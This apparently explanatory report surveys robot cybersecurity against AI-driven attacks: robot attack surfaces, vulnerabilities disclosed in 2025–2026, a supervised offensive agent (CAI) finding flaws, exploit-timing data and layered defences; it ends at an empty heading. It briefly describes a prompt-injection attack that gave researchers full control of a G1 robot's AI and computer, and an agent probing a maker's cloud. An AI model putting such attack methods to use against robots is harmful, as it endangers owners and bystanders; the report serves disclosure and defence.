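# Defence architectures for robots facing AI-driven cyberattacks

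## How robots can be attacked, and what layered defence means

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings, computes a response and moves. Many robots now also connect to the internet. Some lawnmowers and window cleaners take orders from a phone, and some humanoids download new software from their maker. An intruder can use any of these connections too. Robot cybersecurity, the study of such intrusions and how to defend against them, is a young field. The doctoral thesis *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) dates the field's first peer-reviewed articles to about 2016, although robots had worked in factories since the 1960s.

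For years, makers and defenders could assume that breaking into a robot took rare expertise. That assumption no longer holds, because AI models can now find and exploit flaws with little human help. It is therefore unclear whether the usual layered defence, in which several safeguards are placed one behind another, still suits robots, and what could replace or supplement it.

In the thesis, safety concerns the damage a robot may do to its environment, and security concerns the ways the environment, including hostile people, may disturb the robot. The two hardly overlap on an office computer, but a security breach on a robot can lead to an injury.

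### The parts of a connected robot, from the outside in

For *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) took apart a Unitree G1, a walking humanoid from a Chinese maker, and mapped its software. He describes robots as "networks of networks", in which sensors send data to computers and computers send commands to motors over cables, radio links and shared memory. A robot's attack surface is all the points at which an outsider can send data or commands into these networks.

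The phone app and the maker's cloud service are the outermost parts of the system. The app sends the owner's commands to the robot, directly or through the cloud, and the robot reports back. The G1 kept permanent connections to outside servers and sent them data, including sound and images, without its owner's explicit consent. An intruder in the cloud service could watch and listen through such a robot and, where the cloud relays commands, move it. Robots of one make that share software, cloud services and sometimes credentials form a fleet, and an intruder who obtains shared credentials can get into every robot that uses them. Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity AI*, found a set of shared credentials that led from one robotic lawnmower to 267 connected machines of the same make.

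An attacker can use Bluetooth or Wi-Fi if they are near the robot or already control a device near it. Some robots accept a Bluetooth connection from any device in range, which gives a stranger the same commands as the owner. On one window-cleaning robot, which has a nominal Bluetooth range of about 70 metres, those commands include switching off the suction that holds it to the glass. Wi-Fi puts the robot on a home or factory network, where any infected device can reach it. If the maker forgot to close a maintenance service, an attacker may be able to use it to take full control in one step. The owner's firewall helps only if the robot has no other connection to the internet, and the lawnmower had its own mobile-data modem. Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025) point out in *SoK*, a survey of humanoid security, that humanoids are also exposed because they work in hospitals, factories and public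 places, where anyone can walk up to them.

The manufacturer uses the update channel to replace the robot's software remotely. A careful manufacturer signs each update with a secret key, and the robot rejects any update without a valid signature. If the robot does not check signatures, an intruder can install their own software, which will remain after a restart.

The layer below this is an ordinary operating system. The G1 runs Linux, with a master program that starts and supervises 22 services, including speech, updates and walking. An intruder with administrator rights can read stored passwords, use the cameras and microphones, and stop any program, including one meant to raise the alarm. They can also use the robot to attack other computers.

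Middleware sits between the operating system and the robot's behaviour, and the robot's programs use it to exchange messages. The most common is ROS 2, the second version of the Robot Operating System, which despite its name is a set of libraries and tools that runs on top of an operating system. In ROS 2, a camera program publishes images under a named topic, and any program that subscribes to that topic receives them. Similarly, a steering program publishes speeds, and the wheel program subscribes to them. ROS 2 relies on an industry standard, the Data Distribution Service (DDS), to deliver the messages. *Seeing is Not Believing* (2026) lists warehouse logistics, farming, self-driving software and a NASA rover among the uses of ROS 2.

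An intruder at this level can pose as one of the robot's own programs and send false sensor readings to the planner or movement commands to the motors. The first version of ROS did nothing to prevent this. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) reports that messages were unencrypted and the central program did not check identities. ROS 2 includes a set of security tools called SROS2, which can require certificates from programs, restrict which topics each program may publish or subscribe to, and encrypt the traffic. According to *From bits to atoms* (2026), how much these tools protect a robot depends on how well developers write and configure the policies. Researchers have also found flaws in SROS2 itself. Even when set up perfectly, SROS2 protects messages only in transit and cannot ensure that they were true when sent. The G1 ran a release of ROS 2 whose support had ended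 in May 2023, more than two years before the study appeared.

In newer robots, an AI model does the planning. The design in *Beyond Decoupled Control* (2026) uses a language model to split a long instruction into short subtasks. Another model combines the current subtask with the camera image and produces a short sequence of movements, ten times a second. An attacker who can alter the instruction or what the camera sees can change what the robot tries to do, even though all its software is running as designed.

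The motor controllers turn plans into force, and they run far faster than the planner. In *WB-WAM* (2026), which also uses a G1, an AI model plans about one second of movement at a time, a balance program runs 50 times a second, and motor commands go out 500 times a second. The humanoid controller in *RAPID* (2026) sets the torque of each joint a thousand times a second. An intruder who takes over the motor controllers can decide how hard and how fast the limbs move, regardless of any limits set by the planner.

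Finally, the safety circuit performs safety functions, whose only purpose is to prevent injury, such as an emergency stop or a speed limit. In its 2023 guide to securing industrial equipment, the US standards institute NIST describes the classic design, in which the safety system has its own sensors, decision logic and switches, physically separate from the system that runs the process. This separation keeps it out of a remote intruder's reach. Some newer designs let the safety and control systems exchange data, or put both in one device. Defeating a safety function hurts nobody by itself, but it removes the protection against the next dangerous command.

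An attack does not have to pass through the eight components in the order listed here, from phone to motor, so they do not amount to eight lines of defence. *Cybersecurity AI* describes a powered exoskeleton whose Bluetooth link accepted motor commands from any device in range, so an attacker nearby could command the motors directly.

### What sets a robot apart from an office computer

"A vulnerability in a web application leaks data," the security firm IOActive's *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026) observes, whereas one in a robot can harm whoever stands next to it. Other differences follow from the work robots do. In his thesis Mayoral-Vilches compares them with office systems and with the control systems of factories and power plants:

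| | Office computers | Industrial control systems | Robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service life | 3–5 years | 10–20 years | 10 years or more |
| Security updates | Often | Rare; the manufacturer must approve | Very rare; complex set-ups |
| Delays | Acceptable | Critical | Critical |
| Availability | Some failures acceptable | Round the clock | Round the clock |
| Safety | Not relevant | Relevant | Critical |

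These ratings are an expert's judgement, not based on measurements, and they cover many kinds of robots. A welding arm on a production line can't stand idle for an afternoon the way a household lawnmower can. The rating for updates seems least reliable for consumer machines, since many of them can download new software overnight. But the G1 has an update service and still ran outdated middleware.

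According to NIST, industrial updates come slowly because the vendor and the operator must both test them, the operator must plan the outage days or weeks ahead, and the machine may need to be approved again afterwards. An operator who installs a third party's security product can lose the vendor's support, and many devices lack the memory and computing power to run one. Above all, NIST considers any security measure that impairs safety unacceptable.

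Timing further limits the choice of defences. A safeguard that inspects every motor command on a G1 has two milliseconds to check each one for as long as the robot moves, while one that watches logins or update requests can take seconds. A defence's location in the robot therefore largely determines which methods it can use.

### When switching off is not safe

In an office, the remedy for a suspected hack is to unplug the computer, and machine safety has long relied on the same idea. A robot is in a safe state when it cannot hurt anyone. A fixed factory arm reaches that state when its power is cut, because it brakes and stands still. Ding, Cui and colleagues at Siemens explain in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) that a walking humanoid falls without power, and the fall is itself a hazard. Its safe state is a balanced standstill, which its own balancing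 software has to maintain.

To find out where existing standards cease to apply, researchers equipped a small work cell around a G1 robot with a light curtain, an emergency stop and an industrial safety controller. Established methods can rate the reliability of that chain up to the moment the stop command leaves the controller, but no rating exists for what the robot does next.

A command to stand still can also come when the robot may be unable to stop safely. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) formalise this problem in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*. Let *x* be the robot's state (its posture, speed and contact with the ground) when somebody presses the emergency stop button, and let *V*(*x*) be the probability that the emergency program brings it to a stable stance within a time limit, without a fall, forbidden collision or overstretched joint. The state counts as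 stoppable if *V*(*x*) ≥ *α*, a threshold the designer picks. Few states fail this test in normal work, but an emergency can arise in any of those that do.

A window-cleaning robot is a simpler example. Motor-driven suction holds it to the glass, so its safe state is wheels stopped and suction on. Both machines need something to keep running in their safe state, and if that something is software on a computer the intruder controls, the emergency stop can't be trusted. An intruder can also wait for a moment when a failure would be especially harmful, whereas accidents happen at random.

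### Defence in depth

Defence in depth, or layered defence, means placing several different safeguards so that an attacker who gets past one still meets the next. The idea comes from the First World War. In the NRC's *Defense in Depth*, Thomas Wellock, historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes how the French and German armies adopted deep systems of linked trenches and strong points to contain an enemy who broke through the front line. The people in charge of safety at the wartime plutonium reactors in Hanford, Washington, borrowed the military language. Their "lines of defense" ranged from trained operators and sealed fuel rods to a last-resort shutdown device that would have destroyed the reactor. According to a 1957 government report quoted in NRC (2016), even losing a reactor core would endanger the public only if two more lines also failed. The phrase "defence in depth"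 seems to have entered nuclear work at Hanford in 1958, and by 1965 the head of the Atomic Energy Commission was applying it to civilian reactors.

The US National Security Agency promoted the same strategy for computer networks. By the NSA's definition, an adversary who breaks through one barrier promptly meets another, "and then another, until the attack ends". Its paper *Defense in Depth* argues that even the best security products have weaknesses, and that an adversary will eventually find one to exploit. It therefore recommends several different kinds of barrier, each able to detect intruders as well as block them. NIST now sorts the safeguards into five layers: management, physical security, network, hardware and software.

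Designers most easily neglect the requirement that the obstacles be different. The NSA paper's example is a firewall at the outer edge of a network and another further in. If both come from one vendor and share a flaw, they amount to a single barrier. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event or flaw defeats several safeguards at once. Reactor designers worry about this too, but robot designers also face attackers who search for the flaws that safeguards share.

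According to the same paper, the layers raise the attacker's risk of detection, and they lower the chance of success or make a successful break-in "unaffordable". Much of this argument depends on the time and money an attack takes. A human expert who needs weeks to get past each barrier may give up at the third, but software that tries thousands of approaches for a small fee has less reason to stop. It can still set off an alarm at every barrier, however.

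### Offensive agents, defensive agents and four answers

An offensive agent is an AI model that uses tools to search for flaws and exploit them over many steps, with little or no human direction. Cybersecurity AI (CAI), from the Spanish firm Alias Robotics, is an open-source example. In the consumer-robot study, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues gave CAI the name of a product and access to the robot. It then looked for open interfaces, tested them for weaknesses and helped to build working attacks. People guided the process and stepped in when tests reached the makers' cloud servers, so CAI was among the more closely supervised agents that fit this definition.

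A defensive agent is a program built on a generative model that watches a system, judges what is happening and acts to protect it. The same team proposes one for robots. It would learn a robot's normal traffic, notice when an unfamiliar program subscribed to the robot's messages, and respond by changing stolen credentials or closing an exposed maintenance service. The robot would keep working throughout, a requirement called availability. The team reports no test of this agent in the study. Alias Robotics also makes a layered protection product, the Robot Immune System, which the team calls too static for AI-driven attacks. IOActive published an article that takes the same view, but its author also worked on the study, so the article is not independent support.

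There are four proposed defences against AI agents that attack robots. Supporters of layered defence argue that attacks succeed because manufacturers left out layers of protection, and that they should add them. Advocates of defensive agents argue that fixed rules cannot keep up with an attacker that adapts, so the defence must adapt just as fast. A more pessimistic group assumes that intruders will get in, and wants limits on force, speed and movement that hold whatever the compromised software commands. Others propose removing the flaws by using software that developers can mathematically prove is free of whole classes of error.

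A designer can combine these defences. A robot could have proven software in its motor controllers, a hard speed limit beneath that software, ordinary layers of defence around both, and a defensive agent monitoring the network. The dispute is over which of these must still work when the others have failed and a person is standing next to the robot.

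## What AI attackers have done to robots so far

Public evidence about AI agents attacking robots comes from a handful of experiments, most by one company. In the most extensive, published in March 2026, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues used CAI to search for flaws in three consumer machines: a Hookii lawnmower, a Hypershell powered exoskeleton and a HOBOT window cleaner. Human researchers also found equally serious flaws in other robots in 2025 and 2026.

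### The consumer-robot tests of March 2026

CAI started with only each product's name and access to the machine, without manuals or earlier research. Where they could, CAI and its human operators built working attacks and assessed what these would do in practice.

CAI found nine flaws in the lawnmower, several of which led to others. A maintenance service required no password and gave full control of the mower's computer. On that computer, CAI found a login for the manufacturer's message server that was the same on every mower of that make. The server still had its factory-set administrator password, which let CAI list 267 connected mowers and confirm that it could send commands to any of them. The researchers do not report moving anyone else's mower. They also found that their own mower sent its position every 30 seconds without encryption and stored 456 megabytes of maps of the property.

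The exoskeleton, which has two motors to help its wearer walk, had twelve flaws. Its app contained 177 unprotected Bluetooth commands, some of them for the motors. Judging by the app's code, certain values might reverse a motor setting, but the team built no working attack to confirm this. Passwords left in the company's software gave access to a support mailbox with an estimated 3,300 emails.

The window cleaner had the most flaws, with 17. The team sent it 16 different commands without logging in, including movement, water spray and a factory reset. Its update service also accepted unsigned data, which the team tested with a harmless file. The team does not report switching off the suction while a robot was on glass.

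Of the 38 flaws, 16 were rated critical and 14 high. Six of the findings are weaker: two are breaches of privacy rules, two come only from reading the exoskeleton's code, one is a guess based on a chip's usual factory settings, and one appeared only once. The remaining 32 are still a lot for three products on sale to the public.

### How much the agent added

CAI took about seven hours in all, or roughly three with one agent working on each robot. The authors estimate that experts would have needed 33 hours, but caution that their assessment times "do not represent controlled measurements". Nothing in the study supports the abstract's claim that the same flaws would once have taken "months of specialized security research". Thirty-three hours is less than one working week, and the authors reach "person-weeks" by counting several specialists.

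The study also mentions one real human comparison, in which a separate team tested the exoskeleton without CAI and got similar results in about five hours. The 33-hour estimate averages eleven hours per robot, so it may overstate how long experts need, at least for this machine.

It is unclear whether CAI replaces expertise or only speeds up experts. The study claims that anyone with access to such tools can now find these flaws, but it reports no trial with novices. Two of its authors, Olivier Laflamme and Ruikai Peng, already knew how to break into robots and had recently spent a week attacking a Unitree Go2, a robot dog. *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) describes two ways they found to run their own programs on it. One used middleware messages that the robot accepted without a login, and the other used altered data in the phone app. A beginner with the same agent might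 miss a promising lead or stop too early, and nobody has measured how often that happens.

The flaws were elementary. The IOActive article describes them as identical in type to those its author helped find in 2017, when his team found nearly 50 flaws in more than a dozen robots without such an agent. The March results therefore show that an agent can find missing passwords and unsigned updates quickly and cheaply. They are much weaker evidence of how an agent would perform against a robot whose maker had taken basic precautions.

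Alias Robotics makes both CAI and the Robot Immune System, which its papers recommend, so it gains if readers accept the study's conclusion that layered defence is insufficient. A European grant for the Robot Immune System also partly funded the study. These interests are no reason to doubt that the lawnmower lacked a password, because another researcher could check that, but the broader claims need more care. *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026), a later paper, attributes all 38 flaws to the lawnmower, although the March study lists nine for it.

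### The Unitree G1 in 2025

The G1 was a harder target. In a September 2025 paper, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues call its security the most mature they had seen in a commercial robot. They say it contains no hardcoded secrets, but the same paper describes encryption keys that are identical on every unit.

Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre found a flaw in how the robots connect to Wi-Fi. Owners use Bluetooth to tell a new robot which network to join, and the robot did not check the text it received. An attacker within Bluetooth range could insert commands into that text, and the robot would run them with full administrator rights. The same attack worked on any unit because the robots shared keys. According to IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, the flaw affected two humanoid models and two robot dog models, and Makris and Finisterre warned that an infected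 robot could search for others nearby and infect them.

The team then installed CAI on the G1's own computer to see what an agent could do from inside a hacked robot. CAI mapped the robot's connections to its maker's cloud, tried to log in anonymously and was refused. It then prepared sessions that used the robot's certificates, but the researchers withheld them on ethical grounds. The paper describes this as "autonomous exploitation capability", although the agent never entered the maker's systems.

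A third team, Shipei Qu, Zikai Xu and Xuangan Xiao, went further without using CAI. At the 2025 congress of the German hackers' association CCC, they described a flaw in Unitree's cloud service that let them take over any G1 connected to the internet. They also fed hostile instructions to the AI model inside the robot, a method known as prompt injection, and so gained full control of the computer it ran on.

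### The flaws of 2026

In August 2026 Laflamme published another Bluetooth takeover, this time of the G1 EDU, a version of the robot that Unitree lists as a separate model. The attack relied on a chain of flaws. The robot accepted the first set-up messages from any nearby device, but later steps required a secret key. Unitree's cloud service gave that key to anyone with a Unitree account, without checking that the account owned the robot. A memory error in the Wi-Fi set-up program then let Laflamme take control of the computer that runs the robot's movement. VulnCheck's security advisory, *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack*, rates the flaw 7.7 out of 10 and credits Laflamme alone.

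Laflamme showed that the attack could pass from one G1 to another, but tested this on only two robots in one room. Unitree had added the missing ownership check in July, and The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports that the check stops the attack as he demonstrated it. An attacker who already holds a robot's key can still use the remaining steps on unpatched software. New robot software followed on 1 September, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026). It reportedly blocks the whole attack, though Laflamme has not confirmed this.

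Armed forces and security teams use the Vision 60, a four-legged robot made by Ghost Robotics. Three Spanish researchers found that anyone on its internal Wi-Fi could open its control page without logging in, watch through its cameras, steer it and trigger its emergency stop. An altered copy of the control app could also join a session without the operator noticing. The third flaw lets an intruder on the local network disconnect the operator and stop them from regaining control, according to *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026) by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. INCIBE listed no fix when it published the flaw in July, and Modern Robotics & A.I. still found none in December.

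A flaw in Shark's robot vacuums affected many more machines. Each vacuum holds a digital certificate that identifies it to the maker's cloud, and Shark had given those certificates far too many permissions. A researcher known as tokay0 extracted the certificate from one vacuum and used it to control a second that he also owned, including its camera and stored map. In one day of observing one cloud region, he saw the serial numbers of more than 1.5 million vacuums, about 674,000 of which sent a reply associated with the command feature. He did not hack these vacuums. SharkNinja corrected the permissions in its cloud by 20 July, so owners didn't need to install anything.

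| Machine | Credited finders | Most serious effect shown |
|---|---|---|
| Unitree humanoids and robot dogs, September 2025 | Makris and Finisterre | Full control from Bluetooth range |
| Unitree G1, 2025 congress | Qu, Xu and Xiao | Takeover of any G1 on the internet |
| Unitree Go2, February 2026 | Laflamme and Peng | Full control through middleware |
| Lawnmower, exoskeleton and window cleaner, March 2026 | CAI with human operators | Ability to command 267 mowers |
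| Ghost Robotics Vision 60, July 2026 | Charro García, Campazas Vega and Álvarez Aparicio | Operator locked out |
| Shark vacuums, fixed July 2026 | tokay0 | Control of a second vacuum and its camera |
| Unitree G1 EDU, August 2026 | Laflamme | Control of the movement computer |

Only one row credits an AI agent. Researchers may use AI tools without mentioning them, so the credits probably understate AI's contribution. Still, people could find flaws this severe without a dedicated attacking agent, and robot makers would face the problem even if CAI did not exist.

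According to Modern Robotics & A.I., the Robotic Hacking Community, which has ties to the hacker conference DEF CON, opened a public database of security flaws on 2 December 2026. The first analysis covers 1,134 records on robots, drones and the AI software behind them. Attackers can exploit 79% of these flaws over a network or from nearby. Of the 255 records specific to robots, 167 are for flaws that attackers can exploit over a network without a login or any action by the user.

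Only 127 of those 255 robot records, just under half, have confirmed evidence of a fix, against 90% for AI software. Some of the other flaws may also have been fixed, since a maker can repair a flaw without announcing it, but an owner has no way to tell which. The group also judged that 81 of the robot flaws could have serious physical effects, and stresses that this is its own assessment and not a count of attacks.

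### Attacks outside the laboratory

There is no public record of an offensive agent attacking a robot in ordinary use, or injuring anyone through one. In September 2025, Mayoral-Vilches quoted Surve and colleagues' finding that "no major, publicly documented cyberattacks have targeted humanoids to date." The flaws of 2026 have not changed this. The US cybersecurity agency CISA listed exploitation of the Vision 60 lockout flaw as "none" in July, and there is no public evidence that criminals have used the Shark certificates.

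AI agents have taken part in real attacks on organisations. DIVD CSIRT, a Dutch group that warns organisations about security flaws, lists a 2026 hack of the group itself that involved AI agents. A robot maker's cloud service is a similar target, and the lawnmower and Shark cases show that an intruder there could reach many robots at once.

The lack of known attacks is weak evidence that none has happened, because few owners could detect one. While examining the lawnmower maker's server, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues noticed that an outside computer had been connected for 49 days and downloaded about 725 megabytes. They do not establish who ran that computer. The connection may have had a legitimate purpose, but an intruder who only listened would have looked much the same.

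### How quickly attackers use published flaws

People who argue that defence must speed up often cite the time-to-exploit, the time between a flaw's publication and its first known exploitation:

*time-to-exploit* = *date of first known exploitation* − *date of publication*

A value of zero or less means that attackers were using the flaw by the day it became public. The best-known figures come from a website that groups flaws by the year in their CVE number, the standard identifier for a published flaw. Zero Day Clock's *Independent Reproducibility Guide* gives these values:

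| Year | Exploited flaws in the data | Median time-to-exploit | Exploited by publication day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 273 | 771 days | 19% |
| 2021 | 486 | 68 days | 31% |
| 2023 | 505 | 5.3 days | 42% |
| 2024 | 620 | 0.5 days | 48% |
| 2025 | 483 | 0 days | 54% |

The median time to exploit had already fallen from 771 days to about five by 2023, before AI agents could do this work reliably. These dates do not fit the claim in Tom's Hardware's *AI shrinks zero-day exploit time from a year to a single day* that AI caused the drop. Mayoral-Vilches accepts that most of the decline came before agents, but argues that they remove whatever time defenders had left. That is possible, but these data cannot show it.

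Some of the decline is also an artefact of how the site collects its data. CISA opened its catalogue of exploited flaws only in November 2021, so a flaw from mid-2018 that entered on the first day would show a gap of more than 1,200 days, even if attackers had used it within a week. The site substitutes earlier dates from another source where it can, but coverage of those years is thin. The data for recent years, by contrast, skew towards short gaps. By mid-2026 a flaw published in January 2025 had existed for about 18 months, so nobody could have recorded a gap of 771 days for it. Flaws that attackers take up slowly will join the 2025 group later and may raise its median.

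The dates are uncertain too. *Zero Day Clock* (2026), a jericho.blog post by someone who works on the rival database VulnDB, points out that the site it examines defines its measure in two ways. One definition ends with confirmed exploitation and the other with the release of a working exploit, and the two events can be far apart. The site also starts its count when a flaw enters the CVE system, which may be long after the flaw became public. That can make an ordinary attack look like a zero-day, meaning one that began before the flaw was public. For 2024 the site counted 320 zero-days and VulnDB 89.

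Other datasets also show attackers getting faster, but not a median of zero. TechRadar's *Forget zero-days* reports that Flashpoint, the security firm that owns VulnDB, puts the average at 44 days in 2025, down from 745 in 2018. VulnCheck found that, of the flaws first exploited in 2025, attackers had used about 29% by the day of publication, little more than half of Zero Day Clock's share. According to DeepStrike, a security company that quotes VulnCheck's figure, the share fell to 23% in the first half of 2026, while the median time until VulnCheck listed a flaw as exploited fell from 120 days to 80. Mayoral-Vilches repeated the analysis with a European catalogue and found a similar fall, but 99.8% of that catalogue's entries also appear in CISA's.

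All these figures describe the flaws that attackers chose to exploit, which Zero Day Clock puts at about 1.5% of those published. Flashpoint finds that attackers concentrate on firewalls, remote-access systems and other equipment at the edge of company networks. Robots hardly appear in these figures. The 38 flaws from the March study can't appear in data organised by CVE number, because its researchers decided not to request CVE numbers for them. An attacker's speed also matters little when a robot's maker never issues a fix, since the robot stays vulnerable however long the attacker takes.

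### What the strongest models can do

Tests on ordinary software give a better idea of how quickly agents are improving. In 2024, an agent built on GPT-4 exploited 87% of 15 known flaws when it had their published descriptions, but only 7% without them. A year later, the best systems in a test called CyberGym reproduced about 20% of 1,507 real flaws and found 34 that nobody had reported. Finalists in a US defence agency's 2025 competition identified 86% of the flaws the organisers had planted, at about $152 per task. Mayoral-Vilches uses these results to argue that an agent with a modest success rate is still dangerous if many copies can run cheaply and continuously.

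By December 2026 models could find subtler errors. Anthropic tested its Claude models on logic bugs, which make a program do the wrong thing without crashing and which older automated tools tend to miss. With no hints, Claude found 11 of 21 known examples. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that Claude also found new flaws, including more than a hundred errors in a safety check inside the Linux kernel and a bug that gave any local user full control of a Mac. The G1 and the Hookii lawnmower both run Linux. Even after maintainers fix such errors, a robot is protected only when its maker sends out the new version, which can take a long time, as the G1's outdated middleware shows.

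AI may also weaken the cryptography that robot makers rely on for signed updates and encrypted messages. In the same week, the US National Security Agency warned that AI companies had made discoveries that pose a "significant threat" to encryption systems. If a robot's cryptography were broken, makers who could not replace the software remotely would have to recall the machine or leave it exposed.

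The most direct figures for robots again come from Alias Robotics. In *Certifying Ghosts*, Mayoral-Vilches reports that an offensive agent completed 79% of its attack objectives on an unprotected G1 and 75% on an unprotected Hookii lawnmower. Both robots had flaws that the company had described in earlier studies, so these percentages do not show how often an agent would succeed against an unfamiliar machine.

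None of these tests used an industrial control system, the equipment most similar to a factory robot's controller. Success on ordinary software may not carry over to these systems, because they often use proprietary software and unusual protocols, and a wrong command can stop production and alert the operators. But proprietary software alone is not much of an obstacle. CAI worked out the window cleaner's private command language by reverse-engineering its phone app.

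## The case for layered defence

Supporters of layered defence attribute the attacks of 2025 and 2026 to missing safeguards, such as a password on the lawnmower and an ownership check in Unitree's cloud. Engineers have known how to build such safeguards for decades. Supporters argue that these would have stopped most of the attacks within a step or two, whether the attacker was a person or an AI agent.

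### What each safeguard stops

A well-built robot leaves the factory with its own secret key, ideally inside a chip that can use the key but never reveals it. The maker's cloud service ties that key to one robot and gives it access only to that robot's data, so an intruder who extracts the key gains control of one machine and not the fleet. The unique key and the cloud's access limits both matter. The lawnmowers all shared one login, and although each Shark vacuum had its own certificate, the cloud let the holder of one certificate command other vacuums.

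Authenticated pairing keeps out strangers within radio range. When an owner first connects a phone, the robot requires proof of ownership, such as pressing a button on its body or entering a code found under a cover. The phone and the robot then agree on a new key, and the robot rejects commands from any device without it. With this safeguard, the exoskeleton and the window cleaner would have rejected a stranger's first Bluetooth command.

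Signed updates prevent an intruder from installing their own software, because the key the robot uses to check signatures cannot create them. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found that the exoskeleton used only a checksum, which reveals accidental damage, but anyone who alters the file can compute a new one. A careful maker also has the robot refuse older versions, because a genuine old release can contain a known flaw. Surve and colleagues describe a scheme that checks both signature and version and adds only kilobytes to an update.

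Secure boot repeats the signature check every time the robot starts. A small program built permanently into the processor checks the next program before running it, and that program checks the operating system. An intruder with full control of a running robot can still do harm until the next restart, but their changes to the system software will not survive it. In an example from the survey, researchers installed altered software on an industrial robot arm's handheld control panel, which lacked this check, and the panel then showed the operator false information about what the arm was doing.

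Network separation limits how far an intruder can get from the first program they control. Under IEC 62443, the international series of standards for securing industrial control systems, designers group equipment with similar security needs into zones. They must also define and protect every permitted connection between zones, called a conduit. In a robot, the app and cloud connections could form one zone, the planner another, and the motor controllers a third. An intruder who broke in over Wi-Fi would then face a gateway that accepts a destination and a speed but no raw motor commands. The separation fails if the designer overlooks a connection, such as the lawnmower's mobile-data modem.

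A test of an industrial installation showed why separation needs support from other safeguards. *Can ROS be used securely in industry?* (2020), whose first author is also Mayoral-Vilches, describes attacks on several robots, some of which ran his company's Robot Immune System. The paper reports that the protected robots withstood direct attacks, but that the testers hijacked two of them through the control stations that sent them orders. It concludes that builders must secure the robots and the middleware as well as follow industrial guidelines.

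In the middleware, SROS2's access control limits the damage a hacked program can do. A hacked camera program can still send false images, but it cannot publish wheel speeds. Developers can also restrict which other programs it can discover, as *Robot Operating System 2* (2022) explains. These protections are off by default, according to *Implementing a Robot Intrusion Prevention System (RIPS) for ROS 2* (Soriano-Salvador, Martín-Rico and Guardiola Múzquiz, 2024). Even when they are on, a program with missing or incorrect security files can still run unless the developer also selects a strict mode.

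SROS2 has known weaknesses. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* describes three design flaws, published in 2022, that let intruders keep access they should have lost. In 2025 another team showed that an attacker who tampers with the software supply chain can steal the keys. Encryption also delays every message, which matters most for control topics that carry 100 to 1,000 messages a second. More fundamentally, the security standard beneath SROS2 assumes that the operating system is sound and does not keep checking it. DiLuoffo, Michalson and Sunar (2019), in *Credential Masquerading and OpenSSL Spy*, exploited this assumption by spying on the encryption library and by altering a settings file. SROS2 therefore depends on secure boot and other operating system protections.

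Intrusion detection looks for signs that someone has got past the other safeguards. Soriano-Salvador and colleagues built one such system, RIPS, for ROS 2. An administrator writes rules about the robot's traffic, for example that no more than four programs may receive images from the front camera. RIPS checks the robot's programs and topics every half second by default and can also inspect messages. If the traffic breaks a rule, the robot switches to a mode the administrator has prepared, such as one in which it halts or stays out of a room.

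The team tested RIPS on TIAGo, a service robot with an arm, while it ran a program for receiving party guests. In one test, a program meant only to record video tried to send the robot into a forbidden area. RIPS took an average of 0.83 seconds to react over ten runs, long enough for the robot to travel about 1.25 metres at full speed. In another test, RIPS took about 0.15 seconds to respond to a hostile message when it watched a single topic, but the median rose to about 1.1 seconds when it watched almost all of the robot's 213 topics. One stream of 3D camera data was so large that monitoring it slowed the whole robot.

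These reaction times may be good enough for a slow robot on wheels, but a walking G1 carries out more than 400 motor commands in 0.83 seconds. The tests also provide little evidence about unfamiliar attacks, because the team wrote each rule for the attack it was about to launch. The rule for the forbidden area even named the program that would turn malicious.

Logging lets the owner or maker find out how an intruder got in, remove them and close the same hole in other robots, though it does not stop an attack in progress. The log must be kept out of the intruder's reach, since anyone with administrator rights on the robot can delete its files. Somebody must also read the log. A daily check of the connection log would have revealed the outside computer connected to the lawnmower maker's server.

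### Where the defences are thin

For their 2025 survey, Surve and colleagues screened 530 papers on humanoid security and kept 89. They identified 39 attacks and 35 defences in those papers and sorted both into seven layers. Each layer is a part of the robot, not a barrier that an attacker must pass.

| Layer of the robot | Attacks | Defences | Example of a defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | 5 | 5 | Secure boot |
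| Sensing and perception | 5 | 5 | Comparing readings from different sensors |
| Data processing | 4 | 4 | Rejecting commands that arrive late |
| Middleware | 4 | 4 | SROS2 |
| Decision-making | 11 | 7 | Signed AI models |
| Application | 5 | 5 | Signed task scripts |
| Social interface | 5 | 5 | Filtering out inaudible voice commands |

Decision-making, which includes the AI models that plan the robot's actions, is the only layer with fewer defences than attacks. Attacks on this layer include poisoned training data and printed patches that mislead the robot's vision.

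The equal numbers elsewhere give too favourable a picture. The paper describes the social interface as the least developed area, with many documented attacks but few tested remedies. In one experiment it cites, a Pepper robot persuaded every participant to plug in an unknown USB device, which no access rule in the middleware would have prevented.

RIPS is listed as a defence for four layers and SROS2 for two, so the list contains fewer than 35 separate safeguards. Many of the defences come from research on cars, drones or factory arms, and the authors infer that they would also be useful on a humanoid.

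The survey also scores three robots. For each attack *i*, the authors estimate how much of it each defence *j* blocks on a given robot, as a number *ε*ᵢⱼ between 0 and 1. They then combine the 35 estimates:

*coverage*ᵢ = 1 − (1 − *ε*ᵢ₁)(1 − *ε*ᵢ₂) … (1 − *ε*ᵢ₃₅)

A robot's score is its average coverage, with more weight on likely and harmful attacks. Digit, a humanoid for warehouse work, scored 79.5%, while the G1 EDU scored 48.9% and Pepper 39.9%. The scores are based on datasheets and other public documents, not on attacks against the robots, so a robot with a documented but badly built safeguard could still score well.

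The formula also assumes that the defences act independently. Under that assumption, three defences that each block half of all attempts together block 87.5%. If all three fail against the same attempts, they block only 50%. The paper's 1,000 simulated runs varied the estimates by up to 25%, but all assumed independence.

### The arithmetic of layers

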